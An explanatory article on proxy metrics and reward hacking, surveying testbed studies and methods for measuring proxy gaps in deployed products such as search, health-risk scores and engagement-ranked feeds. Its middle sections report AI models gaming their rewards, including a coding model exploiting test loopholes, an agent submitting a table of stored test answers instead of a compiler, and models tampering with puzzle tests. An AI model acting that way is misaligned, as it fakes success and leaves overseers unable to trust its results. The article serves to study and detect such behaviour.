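# Deployed AI systems whose proxy metric was later checked against the true objective

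## Proxy metrics and the experiments where the true reward is known

A proxy metric is a recorded quantity that developers use to tune or judge a system in place of the true objective, which is what they or the users want but is harder to record. A video service may tune its recommendations to minutes watched as a proxy for whether viewers were glad they spent the time, and a chatbot's maker may tune its answers to users' thumbs-up ratings as a proxy for whether the answers helped. Once a system is in use, nobody observes the true objective directly, and surveys, trials and later records each give only a partial measure of it.

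Suppose a company wants its telephone help desk to solve callers' problems, but the phone system records only how long each call lasts, so the manager judges staff by average call length. This works for a while, because staff who know the answer are quick. Then the manager ties bonuses to average call length, and some staff start transferring difficult callers or hanging up on them. The average falls from nine minutes to five, but a survey of callers a week later finds fewer solved problems than before. The difference between performance as measured by call length and performance as measured by the survey is the proxy gap. The bonus increased the optimization pressure, which is how strongly something pushes a system toward high proxy scores. In machine learning, this pressure comes from training, from selection among candidate outputs, or from a more capable model. Hanging up on a caller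 is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy through behaviour that does not serve the true objective. Economists know the general pattern as Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

Reinforcement learning automates the bonus scheme. A program, called an agent or a policy, tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In a video game the reward can be the score. A chatbot has no score, so developers collect pairs of answers, ask people which they prefer, and train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict the choice. The reward model can then give any new answer a number, and the developers train the chatbot to raise that number. The number is a proxy two steps removed from the true objective, because the reward model approximates the raters' choices and those choices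 approximate what would help a user.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y), where r\* is the true reward and r̃ is the proxy reward for answer y to prompt x. It calls a proxy misspecified when the proxy ranks answers in a different order from the true reward. A reward model that scores every answer two points too high has a gap everywhere but does no harm, because the order is unchanged. One that is nearly right on average but scores a confident falsehood above an honest "I don't know" will train a model to prefer the falsehood.

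The gap between a proxy and the true reward r\* is hard to check in a real product because nobody can look up r\*. Researchers therefore build testbeds, which are experiments where they define both rewards, train on the proxy alone, and measure the gap between them exactly. Two testbed papers from 2022, both from before ChatGPT's release, shaped most of what the field came to expect from training on a proxy. OpenAI's rollback of an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 is one reason to ask how far those expectations apply to products.

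### Nine wrong rewards in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated worlds: highway traffic with some self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each world they defined a true reward and one or more flawed proxies, nine proxies in all. They then tracked both the true and proxy rewards as they made the agents more capable, mostly by enlarging the neural network by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the simulator. As a check, they also varied the training time, the fineness of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

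The nine proxies contain three types of error. A proxy has the wrong weights when it includes the right considerations but misjudges their relative importance, as when a traffic reward counts both commute time and acceleration (a stand-in for carbon emissions) but penalizes acceleration too lightly. It has the wrong concept when it measures the same idea by a different quantity than the true reward does, such as using average speed instead of average commute time to measure congestion. It has the wrong scope when it measures the right thing in too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

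| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Error | True reward fell as models grew? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too small a penalty on ill health | Weights | No | No |
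| COVID | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts for too little | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces treatment cost | Concept | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five it fell suddenly at a particular model size. Pan and colleagues called these sudden drops phase transitions. The clearest example comes from the traffic simulator, where cars on a ramp have to merge onto a highway. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is high average speed. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the highway a little. Above a certain size, the networks instead stop the self-driving car on the ramp permanently, which scores higher on the proxy. The many cars on the highway never have to brake, so average speed rises, but the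 passengers on the ramp never finish their commute.

The other failures are less absurd. In the COVID simulator, the larger agents imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both infections and average restrictions low, but the proxy left out the political damage this caused. With insulin, the larger agents lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the safer treatment cost more overall. That counts as a fall in true reward only because they had stipulated that this patient's concern was cost, and a doctor might well have called the same result a success.

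Wrong weights did harm in one case out of four, a wrong concept in three out of four, and wrong scope in the only case tried. Nine cases are too few for a ranking, and the verdicts depend on the kind of pressure. The Riverraid proxy that undervalues smooth movement looks harmless as networks grow, yet when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, true reward rose for a time and then declined. The other Riverraid proxy turned out to be benign for a reason nobody would have derived from its definition: it penalized shooting, so better agents flew better, survived longer and collected points by passing checkpoints. (A few agents instead found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.)

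Pan and colleagues computed the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of an agent, both early in training and when the proxy score was highest. The correlation was positive in nearly every case, including cases where the agent later hacked the proxy. For a real product, a good correlation in current data is therefore weak evidence that the proxy will still track the true objective once a system is optimized for it.

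Since sudden drops give little warning, Pan and colleagues also proposed a detector for use where the true reward can't be observed. It needs a trusted policy, a fairly small agent whose behaviour people have checked and found acceptable. As the suspect agent runs in the simulator, the detector measures at regular intervals how far apart the two agents' probabilities for the possible actions are. The average or range of these distances over the run is the alarm score, and a high score is treated as a sign of trouble. The researchers evaluated the detector by the chance that a randomly chosen bad policy gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 50%. Across five tasks and three versions of the detector, the results ranged from 45% to 89%. No version was dependable across tasks. The one that did best on the COVID task reached 88% there but only 57% on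 the traffic task with the wrong scope. The samples were also small, with between 10 and 23 policies per task, and one of the three researchers had labelled them all. A high score also doesn't show that an agent is worse than the trusted one, because an agent much better than a mediocre trusted policy would differ from it too.

### A reward model in place of human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, all at OpenAI, extended the question from simulated cars to language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are too expensive to collect in the quantities that such a study needs, so they treated the scores of an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language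 model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

They optimized with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n does not change the language model. It draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to an auction in which every bidder estimates an item's worth. The highest bid usually comes from someone who has overestimated, so the winner overpays. Similarly, drawing more answers makes it more likely that the top answer scored highest because of an error in the proxy.

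To plot gold reward against pressure one needs a scale for pressure. Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the optimized system gives every answer the same probability as the starting model does, and it grows as the two separate. For best-of-n it follows directly from n, as log n − (n − 1)/n. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward, counted from a starting value of zero, then fits two simple curves:

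- best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the proxy model and how much data it was trained on. Roughly, a is the benefit from each early step away from the starting model, and b is how quickly that benefit shrinks.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. At d = 1 the gold reward is 1 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.75. At d = 2 it is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.0, the peak. At d = 3 it has slipped to 0.75, and at d = 4 it is back to zero, so that all the selecting has bought nothing. In general the peak lies at a/2b and the return to zero at a/b. In terms of answers drawn, d = 2 corresponds to n of about 150 and d = 4 to about 24 million, so with these made-up constants a developer would have to try quite hard to undo all the good. The reinforcement-learning curve also rises and falls, with its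 peak where log d = a/b − 1, but the two methods use up KL divergence at such different rates that the same d means different things for each. (The second formula also cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000. This is a harder test than fitting existing data, because a curve with two free constants can fit many datasets.

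Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward, and with it most of b, to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. They favor this explanation because independent random noise in the proxy would not, under mild assumptions about the noise, make the true reward decline. Selecting hard on a noisy proxy selects partly for noise, so the true reward would be lower than the proxy score but would not fall. They found that b was smaller for larger proxy models. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

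The two papers differ on the effect of the optimized system's capability. Gao and colleagues expected a 6-billion-parameter language model to exploit the proxy faster than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They acknowledge that two sizes are limited evidence. They also name a larger limitation. Their experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from, but leaves out the gap between people's labels and what people want, which affects deployed chatbots.

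### What later work changed

The 2022 formulas left open how much optimization a given amount of rating data can support. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proves a limit. It treats choosing an answer as picking from a pool whose gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons to learn from and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can gain more than σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where p is the fraction of the pool relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, the KL limit prevents the system from using all the information in the comparisons. When the logarithm is smaller, the system has already used that information, and further optimization only exploits the proxy's errors. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, which means that doubling K requires roughly squaring the number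 of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The best attainable gold reward grew roughly as the square root of log M. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The fit is excellent, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fits almost as well (0.990 of the variance explained against 0.992). Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for data size, so this result fills a gap in their account. The gold reward still comes from a model, which was also the main weakness of the earlier work. Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool, and they leave tests with human preferences and with actual training to future work.

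True reward can follow several paths besides a rise followed by a fall. Khalaf and colleagues prove that for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n, true reward changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then recover late, or fall throughout. Their theorem does not cover reinforcement learning, where the path can be more complicated. In the experiments of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), small language models temporarily switched from hacking to honest solutions, then returned to hacking. They returned to it sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions could earn credit at each step, which suggests that models hack when honest reward is scarce.

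Current models can still show the classic curve, in which the proxy keeps rising after the true reward peaks. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test program with three known loopholes. One loophole let the model submit an object that compares as equal to whatever the test expects. The proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Sustained hacking began around step 164, but about 40 steps earlier, the model's answers to direct questions about hacked solutions already showed a grasp of the loopholes. Questioning a model throughout training may therefore reveal early signs of a change that otherwise looks sudden. The researchers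 also switched an already-hacking model to the true reward for 80 steps. Hacking nearly vanished, but it returned 22 steps after they restored the flawed reward, compared with 164 steps the first time.

Researchers now disagree most about whether more capable systems exploit more. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combined those features. Every model got nearly perfect scores on the visible tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, the reverse of what Pan and colleagues had found. Part of the disagreement is about what to count as exploitation. Most of the gaps that Zhao and colleagues inspected came from failures to make the parts of a program work together, which one would expect from a weaker programmer who wasn't trying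 to cheat. Deliberate exploits were rare. In one, an agent asked for a C compiler produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the table because it had the higher visible score.

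*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of what to count by using arithmetic puzzles, where answers can be checked exactly and a model can cheat only by tampering with the problem or its test. Under reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then trained the other models on about 15,600 worked examples before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of the examples happened to contain cheating, and several of the models went on to cheat heavily, one in 96% of its final answers. This earlier training mattered at least as much as a model's size. The smaller models mostly resisted cheating, which favours the view that capability matters, but one 8-billion-parameter model's cheating rate also stayed near zero throughout training.

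A theoretical result now explains why Pan and colleagues needed a trusted policy to detect reward hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers a monitor that sees only the training record: prompts, responses, proxy rewards and updates. The same record can arise whether the rewarded answers are right or wrong, so a monitor can't be guaranteed to catch hacking without information from outside the record. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) supplies that information by planting loopholes in 89 realistic coding tasks, so that any use of a planted loophole can be detected. The owner of a product with millions of users has no planted loopholes and must get the information another way, by asking people or following up on what happened to them.

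### Five findings that deployed systems could test

The experiments yield five claims, of uneven strength, that evidence from real products could support or contradict.

1. **Proxy and true reward rise together and then part.** This is the usual pattern and no longer the only one. To test it, someone must have measured the true objective at several levels of optimization pressure, since a single reading cannot show a turn.
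2. **More capable optimizers exploit a flawed proxy more.** Pan and colleagues found this in five of nine cases, Gao and colleagues found no difference, and Zhao and colleagues found the opposite. A fair test needs systems of different ability tuned to the same proxy.
3. **The change can be abrupt.** Four of the nine cases in 2022 showed it. Only frequent measurement can tell a sudden drop from a slow one that people noticed late.
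4. **Comparison with a trusted policy can reveal the change, though unreliably.** For a product, the nearest thing to a trusted policy is usually the previous version.
5. **The kind of proxy error matters.** Wrong weights did less harm than a wrong concept, on very few cases. Testing this requires knowing what the proxy left out, which outsiders often have to infer.

All five experiments assume that the true reward is fixed. Pan and colleagues wrote theirs as a formula before training began, Gao and colleagues froze their gold model, and the answer to an arithmetic puzzle stays the same whatever a language model does. Nothing the agent learns can change the standard used to judge it. But someone who has used a product for a year may want different things than they did at the start, partly because of the product. Surveys at the start and end of that year would then reflect different standards,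 so there would no longer be one true reward to plot against the proxy.

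## How a gap is measured once a system is in use

Checking a deployed product's proxy requires comparing it with a second measurement closer to the true objective. If click counts and survey answers disagree, the clicks may misrepresent what users want, or the survey may have reached the wrong users. Researchers and companies get the second measurement in six main ways.

| Instrument | What it compares | What stands for the true objective | Typical error |
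|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test with a second outcome | Two versions, on randomly assigned users | A result other than the proxy, such as return visits | The test ends before the harm appears, or one group affects the other |
| Long-running holdout group | Users kept on an old version for months or years, and everyone else | Usually the same behaviour, measured later | Both versions share the fault |
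| User survey | The system's choices and users' answers | Stated preference | People who answer differ from people who don't |
| Later outcome records | The system's scores and what happened to people | Recorded events, such as diagnoses | Some events never enter the record |
| Expert review | The system's scores and specialists' grades | The specialists' standard | Specialists want different things than users do |
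| Natural experiment | Places or periods with and without a change | Any outcome on record for both | Something else changed at the same time |

### Medical records and a prediction of cost

A gap is easier to find in medicine than in a video feed because a patient's diabetes doesn't depend on what software has shown them. Many US health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial software to score patients and offer help to those with the highest scores. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, and cost seemed a fair proxy because sick people's care generally costs more.

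The software predicted cost well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so a hospital that checked the scores against its later bills would have found nothing wrong. But Obermeyer and colleagues also had the patients' medical records, from a large academic hospital, and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital put patients forward for the program automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. This happened because Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than equally sick White patients, as they had less access to care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* uses the term label bias for this kind of error, where developers train a model to predict a biased stand-in for what they want to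 know. The error is also a clear case of what Pan and colleagues called a wrong concept.

In the study, Black patients were observed to make up 17.7% of those selected for extra help. The often-cited increase to 46.5% if the algorithm were fixed comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced a healthier White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until no such swap remained.

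Changing the prediction target had a smaller effect. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, including one that predicted total cost and one that predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7% under the illness model. The simulation's figure of 46.5% was probably higher partly because it used patients' actual illness counts, which a model has to predict. The software's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same bias. A score that combined predicted health with predicted cost removed 84% of that bias, measured by the extra chronic conditions Black patients had at a given score. All these calculations use past records, so they show whom a new score would select but not whether those patients would have become healthier.

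The medical records probably made the gap look smaller than it was, because they shared some of the proxy's flaw. A diagnosis enters a record only after the patient sees a doctor, and unequal access to doctors had also distorted the costs used as the proxy.

### Adding a second outcome to a randomized test

Obermeyer and colleagues could use only the data the hospital had recorded. But an online company can choose at random which users get a new version, so that the two groups differ only by chance and by the version they see. If the company records both the proxy and a second outcome, it can check whether the new version moves them in the same direction.

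*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Two of Bing's main long-term goals were its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a large improvement on short-term versions of these goals. Users searched again because their first attempt had failed, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked more useful compared with the poor results.

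To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries per month into three factors:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a run of activity that ends after 30 minutes without any. The design of the test fixes the number of users, and queries per session is ambiguous because a low number can mean that people found their answer quickly or that they gave up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise when people are satisfied and come back. For example, a user who normally has ten sessions a month with two queries each makes 20 queries. If bad results raise queries per session to 2.3 while sessions fall to 9.7, total queries rise by 12% to about 22.3, even though the user is starting to leave.

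Kohavi and colleagues argued that users would leave over time, but the surprising result they reported was the short-term rise. Better evidence for their argument comes from a later Bing experiment in which Microsoft deliberately made results worse. Users spent more effort rewording their queries and gradually came back less often, a finding cited in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a workshop of experimentation specialists. Return visits are still a proxy, though, since people also return to a search engine because it came with their computer.

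Measuring a second outcome can also show that a large change in the proxy means little for users. PPC Land's *AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8% in first randomized study* reports a randomized experiment with 1,065 Chrome users in which Google's AI-written summaries cut clicks to websites by 39.8%. Participants' ratings of their search experience did not measurably improve, though a small improvement could have gone undetected in a sample of this size. The ratings give little support to reading the drop in clicks as a sign either that the summaries answered people's questions or that the search engine got worse.

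Random assignment works best when the version one user gets doesn't affect other users, but on a social network it often does. If a new feed makes a user post more, the extra posts change the feeds of friends in the comparison group. Both groups then receive some of the effect, so the measured difference is too small. Companies can reduce this spillover by assigning whole clusters of friends or whole regions to one version, but this leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

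### Effects that take months to appear

Most A/B tests last two weeks or less, according to an industry survey that Sigerson and colleagues cite. Participants in their workshop estimated that on social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a one-week test would measure about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%.

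The effect of a ranking change sometimes reverses over time. Facebook kept a randomly chosen group of users on a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that demote low-quality content such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active than everyone else by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a holdout group that had kept the old ranking.

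Most of the workshop's 26 participants, who came from 15 platforms and four universities, thought such reversals were rare. A review of 200 tests at Netflix found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. But two months may be too short to see what Facebook saw. Sigerson and colleagues also acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, and companies tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the tests that run for a long time aren't a fair sample. Participants said reversals concentrate in a few areas, including changes to content quality, where one would expect clicks and users' interests to differ.

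In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how Google's ads team measured ads blindness, which is users' learned tendency to ignore ads. Showing more ads can bring in more money immediately, but if the ads are poor, people gradually stop clicking on ads. This gradual effect is so small that seasonal swings in the immediate effect can hide it. To separate the two, the team ran a test for about three months and then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what users had learned during the test.

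This gives no answer until the test is over, so the team also ran a comparison during the test. Every day they drew a fresh random sample from a large pool of users who saw the ordinary ads, and showed that sample the new version for one day. They compared its behavior with that of users who had been seeing the new version for weeks. In ten such studies, users' willingness to click rose or fell toward a new level, depending on the quality of the ads. The change roughly followed an exponential curve, at the same rate in all ten. Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited.

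The Google design directly measures how users change, which a testbed with fixed rewards can't do. But Google tracked browser cookies rather than people, so it lost track of anyone who deleted their cookies. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain their results, because there is no reason to expect ad quality to predict which cookies survive. They also note that tests on users can't measure how advertisers or publishers respond.

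These long tests have two limits. First, they only detect the effect of what differs between the groups, so if the old and new rankings both favour clickbait, comparing them will make clickbait look harmless. This is a serious problem when the only available baseline is the previous version of the product. Second, most of them treat later use of the same product as the true objective, so a user who came back every day out of habit, and regretted it, would count as a success. The Facebook result, for example, shows that demoting clickbait was good for activity on Facebook over two years.

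### Surveys, experts and accidents of history

A company can survey users to find out whether they are satisfied, but most people ignore surveys. Suppose 60% of a product's users are satisfied, and that 3% of satisfied users answer a survey but only 1% of dissatisfied users do. Out of every 10,000 users, 180 satisfied and 40 dissatisfied people reply, and the company concludes that 82% are satisfied. In a randomized test comparing two versions, this error partly cancels out because it affects both groups. It does not cancel if the new version changes who remains to answer. For example, a version that drives annoyed users away can raise average satisfaction among those who stay.

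The quality of survey answers depends on the question, even when the answers are complete. Researchers who audited Twitter's engagement-based feed asked people about particular posts. Such questions are easier to answer well than one about a whole year of use. People can also be wrong about facts. In a trial by the research organization METR, programmers misjudged whether coding assistants had made them faster. Surveys therefore work best when the true objective is itself an opinion or a feeling.

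Expert reviewers can judge a system's output without waiting to see how users respond. Search companies can pay trained raters to grade results against written guidelines, and a rater shown Bing's broken results would presumably have marked them down within minutes. The guidelines stand in for the true objective, but the rater did not ask the question and has no use for the answer. Reviewers may also favor the same things that a flawed proxy rewards. If a reward model and a reviewer with no time to check the answers both give high scores to long, confident ones, their scores will agree and the gap will stay hidden.

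Natural experiments help where nobody ran a test, or where an outside researcher can't get a company's data. An outage, a new law or a launch that reaches some cities before others separates people who had the product from people who didn't. Suppose people's average rating of their sleep rises from 50 to 56 in a city where an app goes down for a month, and from 50 to 54 in a similar city where it keeps working. The usual estimate of the outage's effect is the difference between the two rises, or 2 points. This estimate is right only if ratings in the two cities would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which data on the outage can't prove.

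### Testing a proxy against past experiments

Companies can't run a two-year test for every change. Large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, so they decide most of them on a short-term proxy and need a way to tell a good proxy from a bad one.

One approach uses ordinary user data to predict a long-term outcome from short-term behaviour. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) explains that this approach assumes a product change affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures, and that the relation between the two is the same in the old data as in the new test. Both assumptions can easily fail. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on the number of ads at Pandora, an internet radio service, in which methods based on ordinary user data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect and sometimes got its sign wrong.

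A company with a large archive of experiments can check more directly whether the changes that raised the proxy also raised the outcome. It takes each past test's estimated effects on the proxy and the outcome, then computes the correlation between the two effects across all the tests.

Across many tests, the estimated effects on a proxy and on the true objective can correlate strongly even when no change had any effect. Suppose a video service tests two identical versions. By chance, one group gets slightly more enthusiasts, who watch more this week and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, so that group's version seems to have raised both watching and retention. In another test, the same version's group gets fewer enthusiasts, and both seem to fall. Over hundreds of such tests, the two estimated effects correlate strongly because each pair of estimates comes from the same users.

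Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, give an artificial example that shows how large the error can be. Put the variance of the true effects at 1, for both the proxy and the outcome, and their correlation at 0.2, which would make this a poor proxy. The chance error in each estimate has a variance of 2, and the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.7. Covariances add, so:

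- covariance of the estimated effects = (1 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.7) = 1.6
- variance of the estimated effects = 1 + 2 = 3
- correlation of the estimated effects = 1.6 / 3 ≈ 0.53

A company that looked only at its estimates would think the proxy was fairly good. If the true correlation were −0.2, the same noise would produce an estimated correlation of +0.4, and the company might adopt a proxy that tends to move in the opposite direction from the outcome it wants. Tripuraneni and colleagues say these numbers are exaggerated, but in their archive of 307 real tests, the errors in many proxies had a correlation of around 0.6 with the errors in the outcome.

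Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that the bias remains however many tests a company pools, as long as each test is small relative to the effects it measures. Larger tests reduce the bias. With ten times as many users in each test, the variance of the errors in the example falls from 2 to 0.2 and the correlation falls to 0.28. Few companies have that many users to spare, so Bibaut and colleagues estimate the shared error from differences between users within each test and subtract it. Another solution is to split each test's users at random into two halves and compare the effect on the proxy in one half with the effect on the outcome in the other. The halves contain different people, so their random errors are independent.

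Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, use a similar split to judge a proxy by the decisions it leads to. They use the proxy to pick a winning version based on some of a test's users, then measure that version's outcome among the rest. Without the split, any luck that helped a version win would also inflate its measured outcome. Using 123 past tests at Netflix, they estimated that a new decision rule would have increased the total gain in the company's main long-term metric by 33%, and Netflix adopted the rule.

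Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, found that companies should not always remove the shared error before choosing a proxy. The study used 262 past experiments and 69 candidate proxies for profit at the online retailer Zalando. Suppose two candidates have true covariances with the outcome of 1.0 and 0.8, and shared error adds 1.0 to the first and 0.4 to the second. The company sees 2.0 and 1.2, which puts them in the right order with a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the shared error gives the correct values but narrows the gap to 0.2, while the uncertainty from having only 262 experiments stays the same. To order the two as reliably as before, the company would need 16 times as many experiments.

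The argument depends on the better proxy also having the larger shared error. At Zalando, better proxies did tend to have larger shared errors, with a rank correlation of 0.65. In simulations based on that archive, the uncorrected method put 82% of pairs of proxies in the right order, compared with 64% for the harshest correction. A mild correction, which adjusted for noise in the proxy but left the shared error in place, did best at 85%. The pattern would fail for clickbait, since people who click a lot may also buy a lot, while a change that adds clickbait raises clicks and lowers sales. Provenzano's evidence also comes from one company with an unusually noisy outcome, where only about a tenth of the variation in measured profit effects reflected real differences between changes. Companies still need to remove the shared error to find out how good a proxy is, but they may do better to leave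 it in when picking the best of several.

Whichever method a company uses, it usually checks the proxy against revenue or retention, so a proxy that passes is one that serves the company's goals. The correlation between proxy and outcome also covers only the kinds of change the company has tried before. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where engagement after seven days had always predicted engagement after sixty days. A team that had to raise the seven-day figure could send every user a notification every seven days. The proxy would go up, and past tests would give no reason to doubt it because none of them had tried this.

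## Engagement ranking compared with what users say they want

Social media feeds and video recommendations are among the most widely used products that companies tune to a proxy. An app has far more posts than anyone could look at, so a program called a ranker scores candidate posts and shows the highest-scoring ones. In engagement-based ranking, the score is based on predictions of what the user will do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of behaviour, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

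### From predictions to a single score

Machine-learning models first estimate, from past behaviour, how likely a user is to take each action on a post. The ranker multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds the results. For a service that tracks clicks, watch time and replies, this gives:

score = a × P(click) + b × expected minutes watched + c × P(reply)

Suppose the company gives a click a weight of 1, a minute of watching 0.5 and a reply 10. A friend's travel video has a 30% chance of a click, two expected minutes of watching and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.3 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.4. A political insult has a 20% chance of a click, one expected minute of watching and a 9% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.6 and ranks first. If the company halves the weight on replies, the travel video scores 1.35 and the insult 1.15, so the video ranks first instead. Small changes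 to the weights can therefore reorder a feed, which is why Facebook's 2018 change to its weights attracted so much attention.

All the predictions in this example could be accurate. The user may well reply to the insult, but only to say how stupid it is, and the ranker counts that reply in the insult's favour. Economists call wants inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences" and wants people report when asked "stated preferences". Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences, so it serves users well only if their behaviour is a good guide to what they want.

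### Potato chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

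Their mathematical model divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and counts only system 2's preferences as what the user wants. The user views items one at a time. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. The item also has probability p of hooking system 1, and if it does, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. An item is worth v on average while system 2 is interested and nothing afterwards. For every item viewed, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

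A visit then consists of the items the user wanted, 1/(1 − q) on average, followed by p/(1 − p) items that the user views only because system 1 is hooked. This gives two formulas:

- expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- expected net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A user who expects the net value to be negative stays away. With q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1, the formulas give these results as the content becomes harder to put down:

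| Chance p of hooking system 1 | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

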